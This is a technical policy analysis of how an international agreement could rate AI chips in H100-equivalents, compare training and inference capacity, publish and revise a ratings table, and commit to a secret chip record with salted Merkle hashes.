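For the A100 and the H100, speed times bit length is the same at 16 and 8 bits. Some newer chips break this pattern below 8 bits. The GB300, Nvidia's B300 chip as sold in racks of 72, performs 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, three times as many. AMD's MI355X is as fast at 6 bits as at 4. The following values are speed times bit length in each format, using data-sheet speeds without sparsity.

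| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | none | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | none | none | 15,832 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| MI355X | 40,300 | 40,300 | 60,400 | 40,300 | 60,400 |

The GB300 and the MI355X score nearly the same at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits the GB300 scores about 50% higher, and at 6 bits the MI355X scores twice as high. The official rule takes each chip's highest value, which is at 4 bits for the GB300 and 6 bits for the MI355X, and these two values are nearly equal. The H100 has no 4-bit units, so a rating based only on 4-bit speed would put it below the older A100.

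TPP therefore rates the MI355X by its 6-bit speed, which few developers use. The chip's TPP is 3.8 times that of an H100, but its peak speed for 8-bit training is only about 2.5 times as high. An advantage of using the highest value in a treaty is that the rating already covers a move to shorter numbers. Developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit training within about a decade. A rating at 8 bits describes present training better but would need revision if 4-bit training became common.

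### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. The total was more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The example party's 153,370 H100-equivalents would have been about 1% of that.

The unit is a ratio, so its value depends on which measure of speed is used. Epoch AI's figures for the growth of computing capacity use 8-bit speed. Dividing TPPs instead gives the same values for the A100 and the B200, but not for the GB300, which is worth 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP. Google's TPU v4 runs at 275 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits, so it is worth 0.14 H100s by 8-bit speed and 0.28 by TPP. A party with many of these older TPUs would prefer the 8-bit rating.

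The ratings in the example come from 16-bit speeds, with the H100's speed rounded to 989. The B200's rating is therefore 2,250 / 989 = 2.275. Using 8-bit speeds instead gives 4,500 / 1,979 = 2.274, a difference of 20 H100-equivalents over 20,000 chips. The parties should publish the final ratings and not just the method, so that nobody can argue about the last digit.

Some of the approximations in Epoch AI's statistics would be too coarse for a treaty. Its sales estimates combine the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200, because Nvidia doesn't report them separately. Epoch AI also notes that a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system, which pairs two such chips with one CPU, is rated 10% faster than the same chip sold alone. If the 20,000 B200s in the example were in GB200 systems, cluster A2 would rise to 50,050 H100-equivalents and site A to 90,050. Both would be just over their caps,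 so the chip record needs separate types for the two versions.

### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to how quickly a chip can train a large model, because training keeps the arithmetic units fairly busy. It is a much worse guide to inference (running a finished model), because a language model generates one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token.

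Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second from memory, so when serving one user it can produce at most 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for those tokens uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would not speed up the output, but faster memory would.

Nvidia sells two chips that differ in almost exactly this way. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is larger (141 GB instead of 80) and faster. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 on a 70-billion-weight model. Part of the gain comes from memory size. With the 70 GB model loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left for its users' sessions and an H200 has 71 GB, so the H200 can serve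 many more users each time it reads the weights.

AI agents make the shortage worse. An agent may work for hours, and the system keeps intermediate results for everything the agent has read to avoid recomputing them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that long sessions strain the chips' own memory and force operators to move this data to slower memory or disks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. An eight-chip server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour after the testers added shared flash storage, which no chip record would list.

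A chip's capacity also depends on how it is linked to other chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI's modeling gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 connected chips about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a chip of the same generation in a server of eight. A table that rates chips in isolation cannot reflect this difference, although it could list the two systems as separate types.

Better software can raise a chip's output by more than a new generation of hardware does, and inspecting the chip would not reveal the improvement. The company doubleAI used its AI system, Maxwell, to rewrite the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. The company's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the new version reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300.

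Running the same models on different chips shows the combined effect. SemiAnalysis compared the MI355X with the H100 on DeepSeek R1, and its *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — H100 vs MI355X* repeats the comparison on another model. Output is in tokens per second per chip.

| Model | Speed for each user | H100 | MI355X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 tokens/s | 739 | 2,188 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71 tokens/s | 281 | 1,578 | 5.6 |
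| MiniMax | 43 tokens/s | 1,926 | 4,697 | 2.4 |
| MiniMax | 66 tokens/s | 1,269 | 2,917 | 2.3 |

The two TPP-style ratings for the MI355X, 2.5 and 3.8, fall within this range, so neither is absurd. Ranking chips by peak speed can also put them in the wrong order. AMD's earlier MI325X has about a third more TPP than an H100, yet in SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs MI325X* its output ranges from 34% to 88% of the H100's, depending on how fast each user's text has to arrive.

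Nobody runs a chip at its peak speed all the time. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it achieved about 40% of the H100s' peak 16-bit speed. A cap should ignore the gap between actual and peak speed, just as it should count chips in storage, because the party could put all its chips to full use the day after the proof.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to peak speed as a measure of chips' inference performance. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by memory, communication between chips and arithmetic speed. The index expresses a chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents.

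The index must specify how fast each user receives text, because a system can produce more text in total by serving each user more slowly. Nexithon Technologies cites a test of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total, but only 32 per user. With five requests, the same hardware produced 161 per user but only 804 in total, a factor of 60 less. Epoch AI therefore models each chip's capacity on a fixed workload of sessions like those AI agents run.

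On that workload, one GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Since a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, the B300 has about 13 times the capacity of an H100. On the index's scale, the H100 scores about 0.04, the B300 about 0.53, and the GB300 exactly 1.

A gap that large would change how many chips the limits allow. The example's monitoring threshold is 25,000 H100-equivalents, so a site could hold about 9,900 GB300s before it needed monitors if chips were rated by 8-bit speed, but only 1,000, or about 14 racks, if they were rated by the inference ratio.

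World totals show the same divergence. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore grew by about 77%. A party held to a constant 8-bit total could have raised its inference capacity by the same percentage that year if it had replaced its chips so that its mix changed as the world's did.

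The index is better evidence than peak speed of what chips can do for agents, but it would be hard to write into a treaty. Its values come from a model of a particular workload, and other workloads give very different ratios. Nvidia puts the GB300's output per megawatt at up to 15 times that of the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which is a larger model. Those are a vendor's best cases, measured per unit of power, but the five-fold difference between two models on the same hardware suggests that negotiators could disagree widely over the right ratio. A party that owned more of the newer chips would argue for the workload with the smaller ratio.

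### Weighting hours of use

The same problem arises in comparing hours of chip use under a proposal for slowing AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how much computing they use for research on new capabilities and how much for other work, such as serving customers. Each company would log the chip type and GPU-hours for every job, convert the hours into one unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios and results for an outside auditor to verify. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean call the weighted unit "quality-adjusted GPU-hours".

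The choice of published ratio can decide whether a company complies. Suppose a company spends 100,000 GPU-hours on capabilities research with H100s and another 100,000 on serving customers with GB300s. Unweighted, research is 50% of the total. With the 8-bit ratio of about 2.5, it is 28%, and with the inference ratio of 25, it is only 4%. Larsen and Dean estimate the effects of a 15% cap on capabilities research, which this company would far exceed under the 8-bit ratio but easily meet under the inference ratio.

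Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error in such a disclosure to about 6%, even under adversarial pressure. In this case, the choice of ratio changes the result by 24 percentage points, so an agreement should set the ratios before any company reports, rather than let companies choose them. A chip record doesn't include hours of use, but the agreement should set its ratings in advance for the same reason.

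### One rating or two

The simplest system gives each chip type one rating, based on peak speed. Both sides can check the ratings against data sheets, and the proof needs only one sum for each limit. If the main worry is a very large training run, this is probably good enough. It works less well if the parties also worry about how many AI agents a rival can run at once, for cyberattacks or AI research, because that number can vary under the same cap on total peak speed.

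The parties could instead use two ratings, *p*(*t*) for training and *q*(*t*) for inference, with a cap on each:

$$\sum_i p(t_i)\, n_i \le C_p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i q(t_i)\, n_i \le C_q$$

Every chip counts in both sums, because its owner can switch it from one use to the other. The second sum is easy to add to the proof, but it gives the verifier a second upper bound, which reveals a little more about the mix of chips. Most of the difficulty is diplomatic, since the parties have to agree on twice as many ratings and on two caps.

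Another option keeps a single cap but gives each chip the higher of its two ratings. This prevents a chip from getting a low rating because it is weak at one task, but it overcounts a mixed stock by treating every chip as if it were doing its best task at the same time. For example, suppose one chip is rated 3 for training and 1 for inference, and another is rated 1 for training and 3 for inference. Together they have 4 for training and 4 for inference, but their higher ratings add up to 6.

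Counting each chip at the higher of its two ratings also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If the H100 is rated 1 for both tasks, the GB300 is rated 2.5 for training, based on 8-bit speed, and 25 for inference, so it counts as 25 H100s. If the GB300 is rated 1 for both tasks instead, the H100 is rated 0.4 for training and 0.04 for inference, so it counts as 0.4, and a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s. The parties would first have to agree how much inference capacity is as dangerous as a given amount of training capacity. Setting separate caps for training and inference also involves that judgment, but the choice of unit then makes no difference as long as the caps are adjusted to match.

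A sensible compromise would apply both ratings to the total cap and only the training rating to the cluster cap, which is meant to limit single jobs. For the inference rating, negotiators might prefer memory bandwidth to a modeled index, because it is simpler, appears on every data sheet, and is already used by US regulators. The January 2026 export conditions allowed case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

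Memory speed would rate a GB300 at about 2.4 H100s, far below the index's 25, because much of the GB300's advantage comes from memory size, links and 4-bit arithmetic, which memory speed doesn't measure. It also rates older chips higher than TPP does. An A100 with 80 GB of memory has 61% of an H100's memory speed but only 32% of its TPP, so site B, with its 60,000 A100s, would count as about 36,500 H100s and would need monitors.

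### Chips designed around a rating

Once a rating has legal consequences, manufacturers design chips around it. The first US rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that had both a speed times bit length of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB per second to other chips. The A100, at 4,992 and 600, met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB per second, and then with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but cut its links from 900 to 400 GB per second. By TPP, an H800 has the same rating as an H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links were not a serious obstacle at that scale.

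In October 2023, the United States dropped the test for links between chips and restricted chips by TPP and by density, which is TPP per square millimeter of silicon. One set of controls began at a TPP of 2,400, and another at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its area is 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9. Both figures are just below the thresholds.

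The H20 lacks most of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 GB instead of 80) and reads it faster (4,000 GB per second instead of 3,350). For the single user of the 70 GB model, an H20 could produce 57 tokens per second against the H100's 48, while counting as only 15% of an H100. Epoch AI cites analysts who estimate that about 1 million H20s shipped in 2024. Sales stopped in April 2025, when the US government began to require a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

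A weighted cap removes one of the incentives behind these designs. Under the export rule, a chip rated 2,368 escaped controls that applied to a chip rated 2,400, so slightly lower speed was worth billions of dollars. Under a weighted cap, making a chip 1% slower lowers its rating by 1%, and no threshold exempts it from the count.

A party still has an incentive to build capacity that the rating ignores. The example party is 6,630 H100-equivalents below its total cap. Each H20 counts as 0.150 H100-equivalents, so the party could add 44,200 H20s, with a combined memory speed equal to that of about 52,800 H100s. It could put all of them at site D without exceeding the site or cluster cap. A second cap on memory speed or inference capacity would limit this.

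Designers could also exploit the choice of format. If the rating is TPP, a manufacturer could make a GB300 without its extra 4-bit speed. Its TPP would fall from 60,000 to 40,000, so a party could install 50% more of them under the same cap, and each would still train just as fast at 8 or 16 bits. If only software disabled the 4-bit units, the party could switch them back on later, so the rating should reflect what the silicon can do.

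### The example with a higher rating for the B200

Suppose the parties decide to give the B200's 4-bit speed more weight and raise the chip's rating from 2.275 to 4. This is plausible because a B200 performs about 4.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as an H100 performs 8-bit ones. No chip moves, and the other ratings stay the same.

| Limit | Cap | B200 rated 2.275 | B200 rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
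| Total | 160,000 | 153,370 | 187,870 |
| Site A | 90,000 | 85,500 | 120,000 |
| Cluster A2 | 50,000 | 45,500 | 80,000 |

The same hardware now exceeds all three caps. Each of the 20,000 B200s is rated 1.725 higher, which adds 34,500 in total. The full increase appears in every row because all the B200s are in one cluster at one site. A rival with no B200s would lose nothing from the change, so the power to revise a rating matters about as much as the power to revise a cap.

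The party's simplest remedy is to give up 7,500 of the B200s. That would bring cluster A2 down to 50,000 and site A to 90,000, exactly their caps, and reduce the total to 157,870. Moving chips between sites would leave the total too high, and scrapping all 60,000 A100s, the party's oldest hardware, would remove only 18,900 of the 27,870 excess.

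## Publishing the table of ratings and revising it

Besides the ratings, the parties need to agree on which ratings apply on which day, how to count a chip that isn't in the table, and who can change the ratings.

### What the table contains

A table covering the example party's chips might look like this. The dates and the default are hypothetical.

**Version 1, in force from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. Ratings in thousandths of an H100-equivalent.**

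| Code | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia A100 | 315 |
| 2 | Nvidia H100, SXM module | 1,000 |
| 3 | Nvidia H100, PCIe card | 765 |
| 4 | Nvidia H20 | 150 |
| 5 | Nvidia B200, sold alone | 2,275 |
| 6 | Nvidia B200 in a GB200 system | 2,503 |
| 7 | Google TPU v5p | 464 |
| 8 | Huawei Ascend 910C | 809 |
| 9 | Any other AI chip | 10,000 |

A real table should list chips by manufacturer's part number, because one marketing name can cover chips with different speeds. Nvidia has sold the H100 both as a module for specialized servers and as a card for ordinary ones, and the card has only about three-quarters of the module's peak speed. If the table had a single row for "H100", a party with 40,000 of the cards would have to count them as 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 30,600. An inspector can also compare a part number with the label on the hardware.

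Because the ratings are whole numbers, the table must also specify a rounding rule. For example, adding 10% for a B200 in a GB200 system gives a rating of 2,502.5. Over 20,000 chips, the choice between 2,502 and 2,503 changes the total by 20 H100-equivalents.

The unit needs a fixed value too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines an H100-equivalent as the capacity of one H100 SXM, or 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The ratings above assume 989 trillion. Using 990 trillion instead would lower the example party's total by about 155.

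### Tying a proof to one version

The verifier has to know that the party used the current ratings. The parties can ensure this by hashing the whole table, including its version number and dates, and making the hash a public input to the proof. The circuit then accepts only ratings from a table with that hash.

The toy hash function *h*(*x*, *y*) = 10*x* + 7*y*, in the field of 97 elements, shows how this works. Suppose a table rates only two chips, the A100 at 3 and the H100 at 10, in tenths of an H100. Its hash is 30 + 70 = 100, which wraps to 3. If the parties raise the A100's rating to 4, the hash becomes 40 + 70 = 110, which wraps to 13. The verifier calculates 13 from its own copy of the new table and uses that number as the public input when it checks the proof. A proof made with the old table works only with the public input 3, so it fails the check.

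The verifier must calculate the hash itself rather than copy it from the party's message, because the party could send an old table's hash with a matching proof. If the check fails, the verifier can try the previous version's hash. If the proof then passes, the party used the old table, perhaps by mistake, and the verifier can ask for a new proof before alleging a violation.

The alternative is to write the ratings into the circuit as fixed numbers. This makes the circuit slightly smaller and leaves fewer parts that could contain an error. But changing even one rating produces a different circuit, which both sides have to inspect again, and some proof systems also require a new setup procedure. With the hash as a public input, the parties can inspect one circuit and keep it through many revisions. They would need a new circuit only if the form of the table changed, such as by adding a second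 rating for each chip.

A reusable circuit needs spare rows for future chips, perhaps 512 in all. The parties should give every unused row the default rating of 10,000. Software often fills unused rows with zeros, which would let a party assign all its chips to an unused row, such as row 400, and prove that its total was zero.

### Chips that are not in the table

The high default encourages a party to get new chips listed. The example party is 6,630 H100-equivalents below its total cap, so it could add only 663 unlisted chips at the default of ten H100s each. If a new chip were really worth three H100s, listing it would let the party add 2,210 of them.

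A default that is too low has the opposite effect. Suppose the parties had written the table before the B200 existed and set the default at 2,000, twice the H100's rating. The example party's 20,000 B200s would count as 40,000 H100-equivalents if it left them unlisted and 45,500 if it reported them. The default therefore has to exceed the rating of any chip that could plausibly appear before the next revision.

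The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, uses a high value where the true one is uncertain. Some of its entries cover several variants of a molecule and give a range for the damage they do. A footnote in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) requires parties to use the top of the range. Every variant of HCFC-235, which has a range of 0.03 to 0.52, therefore counts as 0.52.

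Another footnote gives some gases a warming value of zero until the parties adopt a number. The zero makes each country's allowance smaller, because these gases enter the warming-weighted limits only through the baseline from which the allowance is calculated. A zero default for chips would create a loophole, because chips count toward what a party uses and unlisted chips would add nothing to that total.

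Testing could replace the default with a provisional rating. The party would give samples to a laboratory that both sides trust, and the measured rating would apply until the next regular revision. The main risk is that the party supplies samples with some arithmetic units switched off. The laboratory should therefore examine the silicon as well as measure the chip's speed, and inspectors should later compare the samples with installed chips.

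A formula is faster, because once the manufacturer certifies the chip's speed in each number format, anyone can calculate its TPP and divide it by an H100's. This is probably the best method for chips on the open market, where customers would notice a false data sheet. For a secret chip, an inspector trusted by both sides would have to certify the specifications. The inspector could sign them digitally, and the party could then prove that it had a valid signature and had applied the formula correctly, without revealing the specifications to the rival.

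### A chip that only one party makes

Listing a secret chip in a public table reveals that it exists. If the example party developed a military AI chip as fast as three H100s and asked for a row with a rating of 3,000, its rival would learn the chip's speed and roughly when it was ready. A code name would not help much, because the rival would still know who asked for the row.

Rating bands make the request unnecessary. The table contains a permanent set of bands, such as "above 2 and up to 4 H100s", and each chip is rated at the top of its band. The new chip would count as four H100s, and the public table would stay the same. Rating chips at the middle of their band would be more accurate on average, but a party could then design chips for the top of the band, and their extra speed wouldn't count toward the limit.

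The following table applies two sets of bands to all the example party's chips. Each band's upper limit is double that of the band below it in one set (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4) and 25% higher than that of the band below it in the other.

| Chips | Exact ratings | Bands that double | Bands 25% apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 20,000 B200 | 45,500 | 80,000 | 48,828 |
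| 60,000 A100 | 18,900 | 30,000 | 19,661 |
| 50,000 TPU v5p | 23,200 | 25,000 | 25,600 |
| 30,000 Ascend 910C | 24,270 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 H20 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,678 |
| Total | 153,370 | 207,500 | 165,767 |

The wide bands overstate the total by 35% and the narrow ones by 8%, and either overstatement would put the party over its cap of 160,000. Narrow bands reveal more about a chip to anyone who learns its band.

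The parties can avoid most of this error by giving commercial chips exact ratings and using bands only for secret ones. If the party had 5,000 secret chips worth three H100s each, it would count them as 20,000 H100s instead of 15,000, so the overcount would affect only the party that wants secrecy. A trusted inspector would still have to certify the band, or the default of 10,000 would apply. But the rival would see the same table and the same kind of proof whether or not secret chips existed.

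### Who may change the weights

Several environmental treaties already cap weighted sums. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country multiplies the tonnes of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential (the damage it does to ozone relative to the same mass of the refrigerant CFC-11) and adds up the results for each group of gases. A weighted compute limit uses the same calculation with chips and their ratings.

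UNEP's *Article 2*, the protocol's official text on control measures, lets the parties change a weight at a meeting if they have had the proposal for at least six months. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the countries voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new weight binds all parties, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

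Adding a gas is slower, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added the refrigerants known as HFCs, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. A chip agreement needs a quicker way to add new products, since manufacturers may release a new generation of chips in that time.

UNEP's *Annex III* records that in 1995 the parties cut the weight (ozone-depleting potential) of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. Its limits were percentages of each country's 1991 level. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 had a baseline of 700 weighted tonnes under the old weight and 600 under the new one. The text doesn't keep the old weight for 1991, so the natural reading is that the baseline changed too. A limit of 75% would then allow 750 actual tonnes, the same as before. If the baseline had stayed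 at 700, the country could have used 875.

Recalculating the baseline cancels the change completely only because methyl bromide is the only substance in its group. If a chip cap were a percentage of what a party owned in 2022, before the B200 existed, raising the B200's rating would increase the party's current total but not its baseline.

The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) is a treaty that capped industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions. It weights each gas by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. Its parties can revise the weights on scientific advice, but a revision applies only to commitment periods they adopt afterwards, so the weights stayed constant throughout the first period, from 2008 to 2012.

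That stability meant countries relied on outdated science. According to *Common metrics*, a history of these weights by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), countries used 1995 values for the first period and then moved to values from a scientific assessment published in 2007, which raised methane's weight from 21 to 25. A later decision gave countries until the end of 2024 to adopt values from the 2013 assessment, and the next review is due by 2028. In practice, governments make these decisions by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule.

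Two rivals can't use a two-thirds vote either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body proposes changes to definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, the body's director can change some limits alone, including the cluster size that requires monitoring, but only for 30 days. The veto prevents a rival from shrinking a party's allowance by raising a chip's rating, but it also lets a party with many underrated chips block a correction indefinitely. If the parties agreed on a formula and let the technical body apply it, they would have fewer decisions to veto.

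### A computer rating that aged

A formula can become outdated as well. For more than a decade, US export rules rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the government dropped it. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for multimedia. As a result, it overstated these processors' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two and made ordinary machines look equivalent to specialized supercomputers.

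The 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April. It counts only operations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The US government had also considered counting processors or including memory and network speed, but these options were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

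No exact conversion existed between the two measures. The main limit of 190,000 became 0.75 in the new unit, weighted teraflops. For some lower limits, officials found a chip whose old rating was close to the limit, calculated its new rating and rounded up. The order of some limits changed, with 12,000 becoming 0.003 in one provision and 28,000 becoming 0.002 in another. However, every computer within the main limit under the old formula stayed within it under the new one.

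Adjusted Peak Performance would be a poor rating for today's AI chips because it measures 64-bit speed, while AI now relies mainly on shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the older H100. Under a cap based on 64-bit speed, a party could replace each H100 with about 50 B300s. A proof that takes its ratings from a public table could still work if the formula changed, because the parties would only have to publish new ratings and caps.

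### When a revision puts a party over its cap

If the B200's rating rises to 4, the example party has to give up 7,500 of the chips to get back within its caps, and that takes time.

A grace period is the simplest solution. The parties publish version 2 of the table now but keep using version 1 until a fixed date. The climate convention switched to the 2013 values this way, making the decision in November 2022 and setting a deadline just over two years later. The delay should apply to everyone automatically, because a party that had to ask for extra time would reveal that it was over the new limit. Until the deadline, the old ratings and caps still prevent such a party from buying many more chips.

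Another option is to raise the caps to match the new ratings. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 March 2013* (2013) did this for EU countries' emissions by listing each country's annual caps under both the old and the new warming weights. The caps under the new weights took effect in the first year for which countries had to report with those weights. The increase for 2013 depended on each country's mix of gases. It was 0.8% for Luxembourg, 1.8% for Germany, 4.6% for Ireland, which has a lot of cattle and therefore high methane emissions, and 6.6% for Cyprus.

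The EU could calculate these increases because its members publish their emissions of each gas. If a party's chip record is secret, an increase calculated for that party would reveal part of it. To keep the example party 6,630 below its total cap, the parties would have to raise the cap from 160,000 to 194,500. The rival would divide the increase of 34,500 by 1.725, the change in the B200's rating, and learn that the party had exactly 20,000 B200s.

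Raising both sides' caps by the same percentage reveals less but is less fair. The example party's total rises by about 22.5%. If both total caps rose by that much, a rival with no B200s could add 36,000 H100s. Raising the site and cluster caps by the same percentage would still leave the example party over them, with 120,000 at site A against a cap of 110,250 and 80,000 in cluster A2 against a cap of 61,250.

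A revised table should not apply retroactively. When new reporting methods led the EU to revise its caps again, the European Commission's draft *Commission Decision of XXX amending Decision 2013/162/EU* (2017) limited the change to 2017–2020 because countries could no longer alter their policies for earlier years. Likewise, a proof that was valid under the table in force at the time should stay valid after a revision.

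The parties could also freeze each chip's rating when its owner buys it. Version 2 would then have two rows for the B200, one at 2,275 for chips bought before a cutoff date and another at 4,000 for later purchases. The example party would stay within its caps without getting rid of any chips. It could prove that it bought its B200s before the cutoff by showing that they were in a chip record it had committed to before that date.

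However, freezing ratings at purchase weakens the cap, because chips bought before a revision keep their lower rating for as long as they work, while identical chips bought later count for more. It can also cause a rush to buy chips before the cutoff. If the parties announced the new rating a year before the cutoff, the example party could use its spare allowance to buy 2,914 more B200s. These would count as about 6,630 H100-equivalents under the old rating, compared with 11,656 under the new one. Setting the cutoff on the day of the announcement would prevent this.

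A workable compromise is to hold all ratings constant for two years at a time and let chips a party already owns keep their old rating for one more period. The example party would have two extra years to replace some of its B200s before the discount ended. Any replacement for a broken chip should count at the new rating from the start, since inspectors may find it hard to tell a repair from a purchase.

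## Recording the chips and committing to the record

The ratings table is public, but the declaring party writes the chip record alone and in secret, so each row of the record has to contain details that an inspector can check against the actual hardware.

### One row per chip or one row per cluster

Each row needs six fields. The B200s in cluster A2 could appear in either of two layouts (the serial number and dates are invented).

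| Field | One row per chip | One row per type and cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 5 (B200, sold alone) | 5 (B200, sold alone) |
| Serial number or count | 1654823001127 | 20,000 |
| Site | A | A |
| Cluster | A2 | A2 |
| Date | 1 March 2027 (arrival) | 31 March 2027 (count) |
| Status | Installed | Installed |

The example party needs 210,000 rows in the first layout and six in the second.

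The long layout allows spot checks. If the party opens the row for one B200, an inspector can check its serial number at the rack, and the verifier learns about only that chip. Opening the matching row in the short layout reveals that A2 has 20,000 B200s, and the inspector has to count them all. If the inspector finds 19,990, nobody can tell which ten are missing.

The proof takes much less computation with the short layout. A party could commit to both lists, prove once a year that they match, and use only the short one for the proofs in between.

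Perry and Zhukov's system for tracking warheads hashes each field of a row separately, with its own random number, so that the owner can open one field and keep the others closed. Applied to chips, this could let an inspector see a chip's serial number and site without learning its cluster. However, the treaty's rules can reveal what closed fields contain. In one of their examples, the United States opens an entry showing that a warhead had maintenance at a plant in Texas, and also opens the link to the previous entry. The rules restrict how one entry may follow another, so Russia can work out that the previous entry listed the warhead as inactive at the same plant.

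### Chips in transit, in storage or on lease

A party could use the status field to exclude chips from a sum. For example, sending 1,000 Ascend chips away from site D is enough to end monitoring there. If chips in transit belonged to no site, the party could avoid monitoring by keeping those chips on trucks indefinitely. A chip should therefore count toward its old site until the new site logs its arrival, and toward the total throughout.

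The agreement also needs a maximum journey time and a procedure for honest delays. Perry and Zhukov describe a Russian warhead shipment that must take between 72 and 80 hours. When a blizzard holds up the train for a day, Russia can't prove that the journey followed the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception and opens only the explanation, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission.

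Chips in storage should count toward the warehouse's site sum as well as the total. A warehouse with more than 25,000 H100-equivalents in boxes would then need monitors. Their job would be easy, since they could seal the boxes and check the seals, though monitoring may seem excessive for hardware with no power or cooling. Stored chips don't belong to a cluster, but a chip that is installed and switched off does, and it should count the same as a running one.

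A destroyed chip should keep its row so that its serial number can't be reused on another chip. Once an inspector has seen the remains, the chip should count as zero. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training through chips, recommends an investigation if one owner reports that many chips are lost or damaged beyond recognition.

Leased chips have an owner, an operator and a tenant, and each may expect another to list them. Suppose the example party rents the 40,000 H100s in cluster A1 to a foreign company, and the agreement counts them only for the tenant. The party's total falls to 113,370 H100-equivalents, so it can buy another 46,630 H100s without exceeding its cap of 160,000. If it then cancels the lease, its total rises to 200,000.

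Counting chips for whoever operates the building prevents this, but a party could still exceed its cap by renting abroad. The safest rule counts chips on a long lease toward the totals of both the operator and the tenant. This would overstate the sum over all countries without understating any party's capacity. The row would need a seventh field for the tenant. Hourly cloud rentals change too quickly for a quarterly record and would need separate reports.

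### From the rows to one published root

Once the rows are complete, the party hashes each one with a new random number, called a salt, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It then signs the root and publishes it with the date.

The salts are necessary because a chip record is easy to guess. With nine chip types, 64 sites, four clusters per site, five statuses and counts up to 100,000, a row in the short layout has only about 1.2 billion possible values if the date is known. A fast graphics card can try them all in under a second. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, a guide to digital credentials, gives a smaller example in which anyone who sees the unsalted hash of a person's age can find the age by hashing every number from 18 to 100.

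At first the verifier sees only the root, so it would have to guess all the rows at once. But opening one row reveals the hash of its neighbor. If the rows had no salts, the verifier could then find the neighbor's contents by hashing guesses until one matched.

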